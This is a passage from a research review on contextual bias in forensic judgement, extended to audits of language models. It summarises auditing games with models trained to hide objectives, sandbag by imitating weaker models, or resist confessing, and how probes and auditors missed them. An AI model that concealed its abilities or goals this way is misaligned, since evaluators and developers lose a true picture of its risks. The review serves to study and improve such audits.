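Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko collected this research in a 2019 systematic review. The review's researchers counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines in a summary published by CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics. One study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton influenced anthropologists' judgement of its sex from the bones. Others compared giving an examiner hair from a single suspect with giving them a line-up of samples from several people.

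Eleven of the 29 studies concerned fingerprints, and none of the other 13 areas had more than three. In 17 studies the analysis covered only working practitioners. The results were strikingly uniform:

| What the researchers varied | Studies that found an influence |
|---|---|
| Information about the suspect or the crime | 9 of 11 |
| How examiners received the comparison samples | 4 of 4 |
| Knowledge of an earlier decision | 4 of 4 |

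Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence. Both reviewers worked for the Innocence Project (Innocence Project, 2019), which works to free wrongly convicted people and has an interest in exposing weak forensic evidence. The organisation had already noted in a poster that there were few studies in any one discipline and that few measured whether a remedy worked (Innocence Project, 2017).

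The table adds up to 17 positive results out of 19, though a study may count under more than one heading. Small studies should not find effects that often. If each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about 11 would have done so. Either the effects are large or some studies that found no effect were never published, and the counts don't show which. The counts can also hide mixed results, because a study may count as positive when only some of its measures changed. Both recent experiments on faces had such mixed results.

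### Two experiments with faces

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of similar faces. An examiner then picks one or decides that none is right. Many systems also display information about each candidate and a match score. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether this extra information influences people's decisions. They recruited 156 adults in the United States through Prolific and excluded seven who guessed the purpose of the study. The remaining 149 were members of the public, with an average age of 36, and presumably had no training in comparing faces.

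Each participant did two tasks. In each, they saw a surveillance picture of an offender beside three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to the offender from 1 to 7, and then chose one of them or none. The researchers had picked lookalikes who were presumably innocent, so "none of them" was always the right answer.

In one task, the researchers randomly assigned match scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three faces. Average similarity ratings followed the scores, at 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20, but people's choices did not. Of the 110 people who picked a candidate, 34.5 per cent picked the face with the highest score, 31.8 per cent the middle one and 33.6 per cent the lowest.

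The other task randomly gave each candidate one of three biographical details: convictions for similar crimes, imprisonment at the time of the crime, or past service in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2 per cent picked the man with the convictions, 26.2 per cent the prisoner and 22.6 per cent the Coast Guard veteran. The similarity ratings differed less, from 3.14 for the veteran to 3.53 for the man with convictions, and the overall test narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Being in prison at the time rules a candidate out, but it did not lower his rating or the share of people who picked him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed that he had been in prison but missed the dates.

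The score therefore influenced how similar a face looked but not whom people accused, while a criminal record clearly influenced the accusation and had a weaker effect on similarity. Race may explain this difference as well as the kind of information does, because the men in the score task were all white, the men in the biography task were all black, and 69 per cent of participants were white. Only 21 of the 149 participants met the attention standard the researchers had planned to require, but the researchers kept everybody. The real offender never appeared among the candidates, so the experiment also could not measure how often such information leads people to miss a guilty person.

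For *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), Curley, Breese and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific and showed each of them 36 clips of a man walking down a corridor. After each clip, participants read that a super-recogniser, someone with an exceptional memory for faces, had judged that the next photograph matched the man, or that it did not, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. Half of the photographs showed the same man and half showed a lookalike. The researchers had invented the judgements, half of which were wrong.

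The kind of message made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.48) because the effects of true and false messages cancelled out, but it did influence which mistakes people made. The percentages below are converted from the published average scores, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the signal-detection formulas, where c is the threshold for accepting a match.

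| Message about the super-recogniser | Same man accepted | Lookalike accepted | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it was a match | 83.5% | 24.5% | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| Had not seen it | 82.3% | 21.3% | 1.72 | 0.80 |
| Said it was not a match | 75.5% | 16.6% | 1.66 | 0.97 |

These figures are rough because they pool people who may have had different thresholds. Still, participants could tell the same man from a lookalike about equally well in all three conditions, while requiring different amounts of resemblance. Thompson's fingerprint calculations assume this kind of shift. The message that there was no match had the clearest effect, making people miss the right man more often (p < 0.001). A false report of a match raised wrong acceptances only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

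### Ambiguity, expertise and examiners' own beliefs

Outside information should matter most when the evidence is weak, because a strong likelihood ratio outweighs any reasonable prior. Most of the research supports this. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which case information influenced judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bite marks more than clear ones, and inconclusive lie-detector charts more than conclusive ones. Dror and Hampikian likewise limit their claim to complex DNA mixtures and accept that it doesn't extend to a complete profile from one person.

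The face-memory experiment tested this directly and did not confirm it. Half the participants saw clips at 640 × 480 pixels and half at 192 × 144. The poorer video lowered accuracy from 4.91 to 4.65 correct answers out of six, but the influence of the messages did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.18). The average differences were in the expected direction. When the right man was in the photograph, average scores after "match" and "no match" messages differed by 0.61 of an answer with the poorer video and 0.35 with the better video. The researchers suggest that the two resolutions were too similar, which is plausible given how little accuracy fell.

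There is little evidence for some of the claims about how expertise affects bias. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that experience can make bias worse, because experts rely more on expectations and attend more selectively. According to Stewart and Kukucka, only one study has directly compared how prone forensic experts and novices are to bias. In that study, experienced crime-scene investigators and undergraduates examined a mock crime scene, and prior information influenced both groups equally. Professional facial examiners do tend to be more cautious than novices, which gives them some protection against false identifications. In the face-memory experiment, participants' scores on a standard test of face recognition did not change how much the messages affected them. This is weak evidence about experts, because only one of the 195 participants scored as a super-recogniser and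 the scores did not predict overall accuracy in the task.

Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. The examiners regarded their judgements as nearly infallible. Most believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many thought bias affected other disciplines but not their own, or other examiners but not themselves.

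A laboratory can't find out whether its examiners are biased by asking them, because a survey of beliefs does not measure bias. Examiners who handle mostly clear cases may be right to worry little, but the opportunity for bias is common. Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about a suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time. He also calls the belief that willpower can prevent bias an illusion, since deliberately trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

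### The critics and the replies

Curley and colleagues, whose review also defended the use of context, accepted that several studies had shown a bias but argued that methodological flaws and unrealistic conditions limit how far their results apply to real casework. They proposed that forensic scientists and psychologists design experiments together. Lee Curley, the review's lead author, also led the face-memory experiment, which found an effect. The article still describes research on contextual bias as in its infancy.

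The objection about realism is reasonable, because none of the main experiments combined working examiners, realistic casework, random assignment and a large sample. The fingerprint studies used working experts, and those in the six-person study believed they were doing ordinary casework, but the samples were tiny. The DNA study used a real case and 17 analysts, but did not assign them randomly. The experiments on faces had random assignment and reasonable samples, but their participants had no experience of the work and nothing at stake.

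Defenders of the research reply that artificial conditions probably understate the problem. Dror and Hampikian argue that a contrived story has less impact than one the examiner believes. Stewart and Kukucka add that real searches return dozens or hundreds of faces, with far closer lookalikes than the three they used. They also note that inattentive participants tend to weaken an effect. These are sensible reasons to expect a larger bias, but not measurements of one. The bias might also be smaller in real casework, since working examiners have a reputation to protect and tend to decide more cautiously than novices.

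Critics also say that context can make answers more accurate. Stewart and Kukucka call this argument dangerously misguided because the court may then count the same information twice, a reason close to Thompson's. This is a good answer to the claim that context is harmless, but it does not show how often context changes a verdict.

*A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) advises forensic organisations to take bias seriously, but to weigh its risk against the expense of resource-intensive safeguards, as they would with any business risk. This is hard to do while nobody knows how large the risk is in ordinary casework.

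### When the answer depends on the context

Some forensic questions cannot be answered without outside information. A medical examiner certifies the cause of a death, such as a gunshot wound, and its manner, which may be natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. The same wound can result from suicide or homicide. For *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022), Dror, Wolf and colleagues emailed 1,111 members of an American association of medical examiners, and 252 responded.

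Everyone received the same autopsy photographs from four deaths, each caused by a single gunshot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive stories and scene photographs pointing to suicide or to homicide, either before or after the autopsy photographs, and asked for a verdict at each stage. In one case, a security guard had shot a colleague and then met the police. In the suicide version, officers lost sight of her behind a car and heard a single shot. In the homicide version, she began to raise her gun and the officers fired.

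| Background story | Final verdicts of suicide | Final verdicts of homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to suicide | 153 | 25 |
| Pointed to homicide | 10 | 181 |

This effect is far larger than in any of the fingerprint or face experiments, but most of it is not error, because the officers' account of shooting the guard was the best evidence available to a pathologist. The verdicts that people gave before they heard any story are more worrying. Of 269 such verdicts, 142 were homicide, 34 suicide, 11 accident and only 82 undetermined, so about 70 per cent of people chose a specific manner of death from photographs alone, and the story could later overturn that choice. Among those who then heard the suicide story, verdicts of suicide rose from 18 to 94 and homicide fell from 66 to 5.

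The order of the story and the photographs also affected the final verdict. When the suicide story came last, 68 per cent of final verdicts were suicide, compared with 45 per cent when it came first. For homicide the shares were 80 and 59 per cent. Recording a judgement of the body first did not stop the story from influencing the final verdict, but it did preserve the judgement based on the photographs alone. These percentages are approximate, because between 35 and 56 per cent of answers were missing, depending on the group and the case.

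Dror and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 133 participants received identical medical findings about an injured child but reached different verdicts because of non-medical details. Background information can also be a statistical association, whereas the story about the guard describes how this particular death happened. Dror gives the example of a pathologist who has seen more homicide verdicts when a child died in the care of the mother's boyfriend than in the care of a relative. If the expectation of homicide also influenced those earlier verdicts, each new verdict strengthens the pattern that produced it.

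### What an interpretability audit shares with these tasks

An auditor who reads a faint feature or an ambiguous phrase faces evidence much like a smudged fingerprint. There is no fixed rule for how strong the evidence must be, and the auditor can often call it inconclusive. In both settings, software ranks and names the candidates, and a feature labeled "concealment" could influence an auditor much as a match score influenced examiners. Auditors of real models also seldom learn whether they were right, and Stewart and Kukucka point out that people need this feedback to become more accurate with experience.

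Describing what a feature responds to is like comparing fingerprints, while deciding whether a model is deceptive is more like deciding the manner of a death. In a verdict on deception, the model's training history plays mostly the same role as the carer's identity in a ruling on a child's death. It changes what is probable but doesn't describe what the model did in a given transcript. Relying on either kind of information could also be self-confirming. If auditors give retrained models the benefit of the doubt, their records will show that retrained models are clean.

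It is less certain which way a model's training history would sway an auditor. Most forensic experiments use incriminating information, but news of a successful retraining is reassuring, at least to a trusting auditor. The closest parallel is the super-recogniser's "no match", which made people miss the right man. The prison alibi should have been just as reassuring, but it had no detectable effect.

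A fingerprint examiner can't ask for a new mark from the crime scene, but an auditor can run further tests on the model, which could correct a biased first impression. However, an audit is an open-ended search, unlike the comparison of two given prints, so an auditor who expects nothing may never look in the right place. Experiments that give people a fixed piece of evidence cannot measure this.

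The most realistic forensic design, in which researchers returned old prints to examiners as new cases, would be hard to copy with interpretability auditors. It was possible because examiners see so many prints. An auditing team that studies a handful of checkpoints in depth would probably recognise one it had already examined.

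## Auditing exercises in which investigators did not know how the model was trained

Researchers can check an auditor's verdict only if they already know the right answer, and nobody knows it for an ordinary model. They therefore build models for auditing games, in which one team trains a particular behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it. The second team is not told what the behaviour is, because the game tests whether they can discover it.

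Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and then to conceal it. Blinded human teams investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of the four found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This sample is too small to establish a success rate, since the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent. The teams were asked to identify the objective, so the game did not measure how often they would have reported one in a model that had none. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to their own game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* for this reason.

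### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Most of Taylor's team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. A developer relying on the test might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag by performing like a weaker model on some tests and left the other three harmless. It also gave some of the five models odd habits unrelated to sandbagging. An auditing team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

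The auditors received the models' weights, transcripts and test scores. The rules barred them from learning which models were sandbagging, what strategies the red team had used, or what data it had trained on. The rules also barred them from working out which public model each of the five came from, because comparing a model with its original could have exposed a loss of performance. Anyone who thought they had seen such information had to disclose it, though this rule catches only the leaks that people notice. The precautions were sensible, and they also included a referee to enforce the rules and a trial game, which the researchers played first, partly to look for gaps in the information barriers.

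Another rule barred the auditors from using one suspect model as evidence about another, since a real evaluator may have only one model to examine. They could compare each suspect model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew to be harmless.

In phase one, the investigators had 160 person-hours (32 per model) to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, they had another 80 (16 per model) and could also train the models. They received no feedback on their performance between the phases. For each model, they stated a credence, their probability that it was a sandbagger.

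| Model | What it was | Credence after phase one | Credence after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the auditors classified only Oak correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrongly cleared Cedar, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their verdict on Oak seems to have rested mainly on a mistaken belief, held with 92 per cent confidence, that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test. They were 75 per cent confident that it was sandbagging on the computer-security puzzles, where it was.

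After phase two, the auditors were right about two of the five models. They had trained models on a single worked example of a test and checked whether the scores jumped. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, so the auditors changed their verdict on it. They also lowered their credence in Maple. But they abandoned their correct verdict on Oak, because training it on other tasks had not improved its puzzle scores and they had no time to train it on the puzzles. The researchers later found that training Oak on the puzzles would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

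Harmless models sometimes improved as well. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it, even though their harmless reference model had gained ten points on another test.

The phase-one result is only weak evidence that the auditors did worse than chance, although Taylor and colleagues describe it as worse than random. Someone who flagged four of the five models at random would have had a 40 per cent chance of clearing one of the two sandbaggers, and so of also getting exactly one model right. With one team and five models, the exercise can reveal ways an audit fails but cannot estimate error rates. The researchers say the same, and add that they couldn't repeat the game with a team that already knew the answers.

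The stated credences are also hard to interpret. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagger at least 90 per cent and every harmless model at most 50. A credence between those limits lost the game either way, so an auditor who believed 70 per cent had a reason to report something else. Taylor and colleagues think it likely that the auditors exaggerated for this reason. Consistent with this, none of the 15 overall credences the auditors gave across the trial game and both phases was between 50 and 90, and three were exactly 49. A rule that penalised the squared difference between the credence and the truth would have rewarded honest answers, and the credences would then have shown how much each piece of evidence had changed the auditors' views.

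### How expectation made harmless models look guilty

Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors had access to the original as their example of a harmless model, but they still found much of Yew's behaviour suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the auditors expected the suspects to be more capable than the reference model, and when one was not, they mistook its weakness for concealment.

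The suspicion was reasonable, because a sandbagger in this game could also perform like a weaker model. One fact about Yew's origin would have cleared Yew immediately, but the rules prevented the auditors from learning it. Hiding a model's history can therefore cause false alarms as well as prevent them.

The language-model agents that the auditors used to compare transcripts and look for signs of deliberate failure made similar mistakes. An agent looking for sandbagging can interpret any score as a sign of it. One agent noted that Baobab had answered 49.9 per cent of the science questions correctly, against 30 per cent for the reference model, and suggested that a score so close to half might be deliberate, meant to look neither too weak nor too strong. In the researchers' own measurements, Baobab in fact did better on these questions than the model from which the red team had made it, by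 55 per cent to 42.

The trial game had gone much better. Its three harmless models were ordinary public models without added behaviours, and the auditors gave them credences of 15, 15 and 30 per cent for sandbagging. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, which made obviously deliberate errors, and gave the other 49 per cent. A heavily trained release candidate will have unusual behaviours of its own, so the false alarms in the final game may be closer to what auditors would face in practice. But the red team chose the behaviours it added to mislead the auditors, and those that ordinary training produces may be less confusing.

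### Signals that were easier to read afterwards

The best evidence in phase one came from linear probes for deception. The auditors built them from the activations of a model they had told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests and at two depths in the network, and no other model showed this so consistently. The auditors still left Cedar at 25 per cent because they couldn't be sure the probes were measuring deception.

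The auditors had good reasons to doubt the probes. On Baobab, an odd habit of phrasing set them off. Maple was harmless, but its scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, which added to the suspicion of it. When the auditors instructed Oak to underperform, its scores did not rise, so they rightly disregarded its probes. Even Cedar's results were puzzling, because the probes tended to indicate more deception when the model played tic-tac-toe correctly than when it blundered.

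Once the researchers knew which models were which, they could explain most of this. Cedar's scores fell when they switched off its underperformance, so the probes had been right. Maple's high scores disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set of conversations as the baseline, so that alarm had been a calibration problem. Both explanations come from proper tests and are probably correct. But only the red team had known how to switch off Cedar's underperformance, and the auditors had no reason to prefer one baseline to the other. Researchers who know that Maple is harmless have a reason to keep looking for a baseline that removes the alarm, and if they know that Cedar is sandbagging, they have less reason to question a high score.

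Taylor and colleagues warn that success in this later analysis is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won while blind. This is partly because the auditors had time to try only a few methods and settings during the game, whereas the researchers could continue afterwards until something worked. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders, random noise added to the weights, and probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and none of these would clearly have won the game.

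The researchers remained divided about the autoencoders. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were more prominent in the two sandbagging models than in the Llama model the red team had made them from. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the unmodified Llama model was labelled as the assistant explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, even though the model had not explicitly refused anything. Taylor and colleagues point out that auditors who found that label in a suspect model might have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

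This later work is the closest the exercise came to comparing blinded auditors with informed ones. The informed ones did not find a decisive method either, which suggests that the poor result was due more to unreliable tools than to blinding. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because by then the two teams were working together, without a time limit, and partly with methods that the auditors had not used.

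### AuditBench and the agent that knows there is something to find

Human teams can play a given auditing game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They ran it 16 times on each of AuditBench's 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in all. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 implanted behaviours, which range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

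In each run, the agent questioned the model, used any extra tool it had, and submitted up to ten guesses about the behaviour. Another language model, which was given the right answer, counted the run as a success if any guess matched.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format; a helper model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
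| The model writes the user's next message; a helper model sets up many conversations | 53.2% |
| The agent chooses the first words of the model's answer; a helper model writes many versions | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

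Tools that read or alter a model's internals did less well than the best behavioural methods, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the same tools than with chat alone.

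One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, this model was one of the 12, out of 56, that the researchers had used to develop their tools, judging the output against the known behaviours. Although the agent was blind, these figures may therefore overstate how well the tools work.

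The Petri summaries did not raise the overall success rate, but they changed what the agent found. In 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users who were wrong. With the summaries, it did so in 41. It identified a strong concern about animal welfare less often with the summaries, in 37 runs instead of 60. Agents with the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with the summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries hardly ever raised.

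For an auditor, a summary of earlier tests is part of the model's history. Here the summaries influenced where the agent looked, which helped when they pointed to the right place and hurt when they did not. They were also direct evidence about the model, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of irrelevant information. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same summaries.

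All of these rates describe an agent that knew there was something to find. It was told in its instructions that the researchers had deliberately inserted a behaviour, and was reminded during the investigation that "there IS a specific quirk". It was also told to keep searching even if it was certain of its answer and to submit close to ten candidates if the evidence supported that many, and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

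Every model in the set has an implanted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure false positives. Its scoring also rewards a wide range of guesses. An agent that submitted the same ten guesses about every model, without examining any of them, would succeed on 71 per cent of models if all ten were among the 14 behaviours, which would beat the best tool in the table. The real agent had no list of behaviours, so it can't have done this, but a tool could improve its score partly by encouraging more varied guesses. Some guesses scored as wrong may describe real problems, because the researchers did not remove the oddities that Llama already had.

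### What auditors report about sound models

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave an auditor some models with nothing implanted. They mainly studied a method of exposing the secretive AuditBench models. They trained a student model to imitate a secretive model's answers to ordinary requests, hoping it would pick up the hidden behaviour without the habit of concealing it. They used 14 of the models, one for each behaviour.

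To test whether an auditor could use what the students revealed, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a random sample of a model's answers to questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" The auditor had to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It had no list of candidate behaviours, and Anthropic had trained it on data that predated AuditBench.

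When the instructions pressed the model to state its goal, the auditor needed only three answers to identify at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 per cent of samples from students, compared with 38 per cent from the original secretive models. With 20 answers, the figures were 87 and 80 per cent. Even with 50 answers, the auditor gave a precise description, which also had to say how the behaviour shows itself, for 49 per cent of samples from students and 62 per cent from the originals. It typically noticed that a student favoured animal welfare but missed that the student withheld information from users who might harm animals.

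The choice of students was not blinded. The researchers had saved checkpoints throughout each student's training, and for this test they chose the one that confessed most often, according to a judge that knew the true behaviour. They did this to imitate a developer that audits every checkpoint, which would have taken a lot of resources to do in full. But a real developer would not know in advance which checkpoint was most revealing, so the comparison probably favours the students.

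The auditor did much worse with sound models. The table gives the results when it had read 50 answers.

| Model with nothing implanted | Instructions given to the model | Auditor concluded "no hidden quirk" |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Must not deny having a goal | 8% |
| Student of a harmless model | Must not deny having a goal | 18% |
| Original Llama | Version that encourages honesty | 49% |
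| Original Llama | Generic, with a fictional name | 53% |

Under the strictest instructions, the auditor reported a hidden behaviour in 92 per cent of samples from the original Llama. Even if it had reported one in every flawed model, the likelihood ratio of such a report would be at most 1/0.92, or 1.09. A report would then raise a 10 per cent prior probability of a real problem to at most 10.8 per cent. The generic instructions are better but still poor, with a ratio of at most 1/0.47, or 2.1. The auditor's description of the behaviour can be much more informative than the bare claim that one exists. Its false reports about sound models mostly described a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which it could have attributed to almost any chatbot.

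Much of the problem comes from the models' answers. A model instructed not to deny having a goal will make one up, and a careful auditor who reads 50 such answers has what looks like evidence of a goal. An auditor who knew that nobody had implanted anything could have dismissed the answers as invented, but would have been just as ready to dismiss a true report of a goal.

Prasanna and colleagues also tested whether a judge that knew the right answer would accept vague answers too readily. They had it score the answers of a harmless model's student against each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 behaviours, the judge counted at most 1.5 per cent of the answers as confessions at any checkpoint. For the other two, a wish for emotional attachment and a habit of self-promotion, the figure reached 16.5 per cent, because talk of keeping users engaged partly matched both. An informed judge can therefore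 be reliable when the behaviour is distinctive but too generous when it resembles something models say anyway.

Liu and Yang (2026) blinded their auditor more thoroughly in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. The models they audited are far simpler than language models and predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient, such as age and blood pressure. The auditor could request predictions but not look inside the models. The researchers trained eight sound models on data from a trial with 19,435 patients, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third's predictions jumped implausibly at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

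The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, examined each of the 32 models three times. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws and were the same for sound and flawed models of a given kind. The researchers gave the models random names and set the answer key and judging rules before the first run, and a program applied the rules. While reviewing the setup, they found that error messages could reveal the layer of code that added a flaw, and they closed this leak before any audit began. They also logged all the auditor's requests and found no attempt to access anything behind the predictions. Such a log reveals leaks that a disclosure rule would miss, but it is much easier to keep for a program than for a team of people.

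The auditor didn't know what to look for, but it found the planted flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models, all of which were simple. It ran three times on each model, and the three runs always agreed. A script that the researchers wrote to detect the three kinds of flaw succeeded on all 24.

The auditor also reported many other things. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60 per cent failed, although the researchers had expected no more than 10 per cent to fail. Most of the failed reports described real jumps in the model's predictions that were too small to count. A jump had to change the odds by about 28 per cent to pass the check, while the planted jumps changed them by a factor of 2.7. However, 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. The failure rate depends partly on the researchers' choice of cut-off, and in a real audit people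 would have to investigate the failed reports too.

The auditor also listed 601 relationships in the sound models that it found unexpected. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of variables with random directions. Liu and Yang also tried checking the relationships against the training data first and dropping those that failed. Of the rest, 33 per cent held in later patients, similar to the 30 per cent for candidates from a simple statistical scan. The check removed many of the auditor's mistakes without anyone telling it how the models had been made.

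### Knowing that there may be a planted fault

In all of these exercises, researchers hid information from the auditors to make the test fair. They never compared two groups of auditors who had the same tools and time and differed only in what they knew of the model's training, so they did not measure whether blinding improves an audit. The evidence about people is especially limited because only five teams of human auditors took part, all in the four-team game and the sandbagging game.

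The blinding was also incomplete. The auditors did not know which fault the researchers had planted, but most of them knew, or could guess, that there might be one. The team in the sandbagging game had just finished a trial and learned from the researchers that two of its five models were sandbagging. Liu and Yang did not mention planted flaws but still asked for a list of problems, and an auditor asked for such a list is likely to produce one. An auditor who expects a fault has outside information about the model, like a fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession, and so has a reason to see a faint signal as that fault.

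Expecting a fault is reasonable in a game, where faults are common. If an auditor's reports have a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the earlier example, and two in five models are flawed, a report of a problem means a 73 per cent chance that there is one. For a retrained checkpoint with a 5 per cent prior, the same report means only a 17 per cent chance. People who learn from games how strong a signal needs to be will report problems too readily in ordinary audits.

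Auditors also search longer when they expect to find something. AuditBench's agent continued because it had been told there was something to find. An auditor of a real model has no such assurance and may reasonably stop after a week without results. Success rates from auditing games therefore probably overstate how often the same auditors would find a rare problem in practice.

The auditors in the sandbagging game flagged three harmless models because they expected trouble. The training history that a real auditor knows will often have the opposite effect, because news of a successful retraining is reassuring. An auditor who expects a model to be sound is more likely to make the mistake these auditors made when they were ready to deploy Cedar, whose probe scores were high on test after test.

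## Experiments on people and language models given outside information about what they judge

None of the auditing exercises compared blinded auditors with informed ones. That comparison is easier when the auditor is a language model, because researchers can give it the same evidence twice with one sentence changed in its instructions, and repeat the test thousands of times. They know exactly what it has read, and it doesn't remember its earlier answers.

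Language models already do some auditing. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes one that audited clinical prediction networks from start to finish, using a calculator and the networks' answers to its queries. The model reported the networks' random quirks as faithfully as the patterns researchers had planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing model could use two turns of a limited investigation to see an interpretability tool's output. But so far, researchers have tested the effect of outside information mainly on models that grade writing or look for security flaws in code.

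### How people read explanations of a model's answers

*HIVE* recruited 950 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and divided them among 19 studies of image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with an explanation of the classifier's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Some explanations were heatmaps of the regions that supported the answer, and others matched parts of the photograph to patches of training images. The researchers left out the names of the species, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

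| Method of explanation | Right answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet (matching patches) | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree (matching patches in a decision tree) | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong answers with every explanation method. The GradCAM figures give a signal-detection d′ of about 0.15, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they accepted both readily. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But no group saw the answers without explanations, so part of the effect may be ordinary trust in a computer.

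In a second task, people saw four candidate answers, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With GradCAM, people succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the classifier had been right and 26 per cent when it had been wrong. In a variation that used photographs of everyday objects, the researchers also told people what each photograph showed, and accuracy fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the name led people to prefer heatmaps that outlined the named object, which was a poor guide to the right answer. True and apparently relevant information may therefore draw people's attention to the wrong feature of an explanation.

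Later research on people has had mixed results. The literature review in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of language models that check code, reports that explanations can make people rely too heavily on an AI assistant, but that they reduce this overreliance when checking the assistant's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Claims about a model's hidden reasoning are hard to check, so interpretability auditors probably don't get this benefit.

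*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) used a task closer to an audit, which was to decide from sparse-autoencoder features whether a developer had trained a model on toxic comments. The top three features carried nearly all the useful information, but the decisions did not make full use of it. However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of a person.

### Judges that see an earlier score

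Companies use language models to grade text and to decide whether a draft needs another revision. When a model grades a new round, its input can include the grade from the previous one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether the old grade influences the new one. Psychologists call this influence anchoring. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent.

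The researchers had a language model write 20 answers of competent but not exceptional quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models graded each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- **No history.** The judge saw the task, the answer and the grading rules.
- **Revision.** The judge also read that the answer was a revision.
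- **Revision with an earlier score.** The judge read that the answer was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer, but presented it as genuine. Each judge graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four levels of randomness in its output. That made 192,000 gradings, of which 185,271 were usable. The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the one with no history. The numbers after the names of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models give their size in billions of parameters.

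| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
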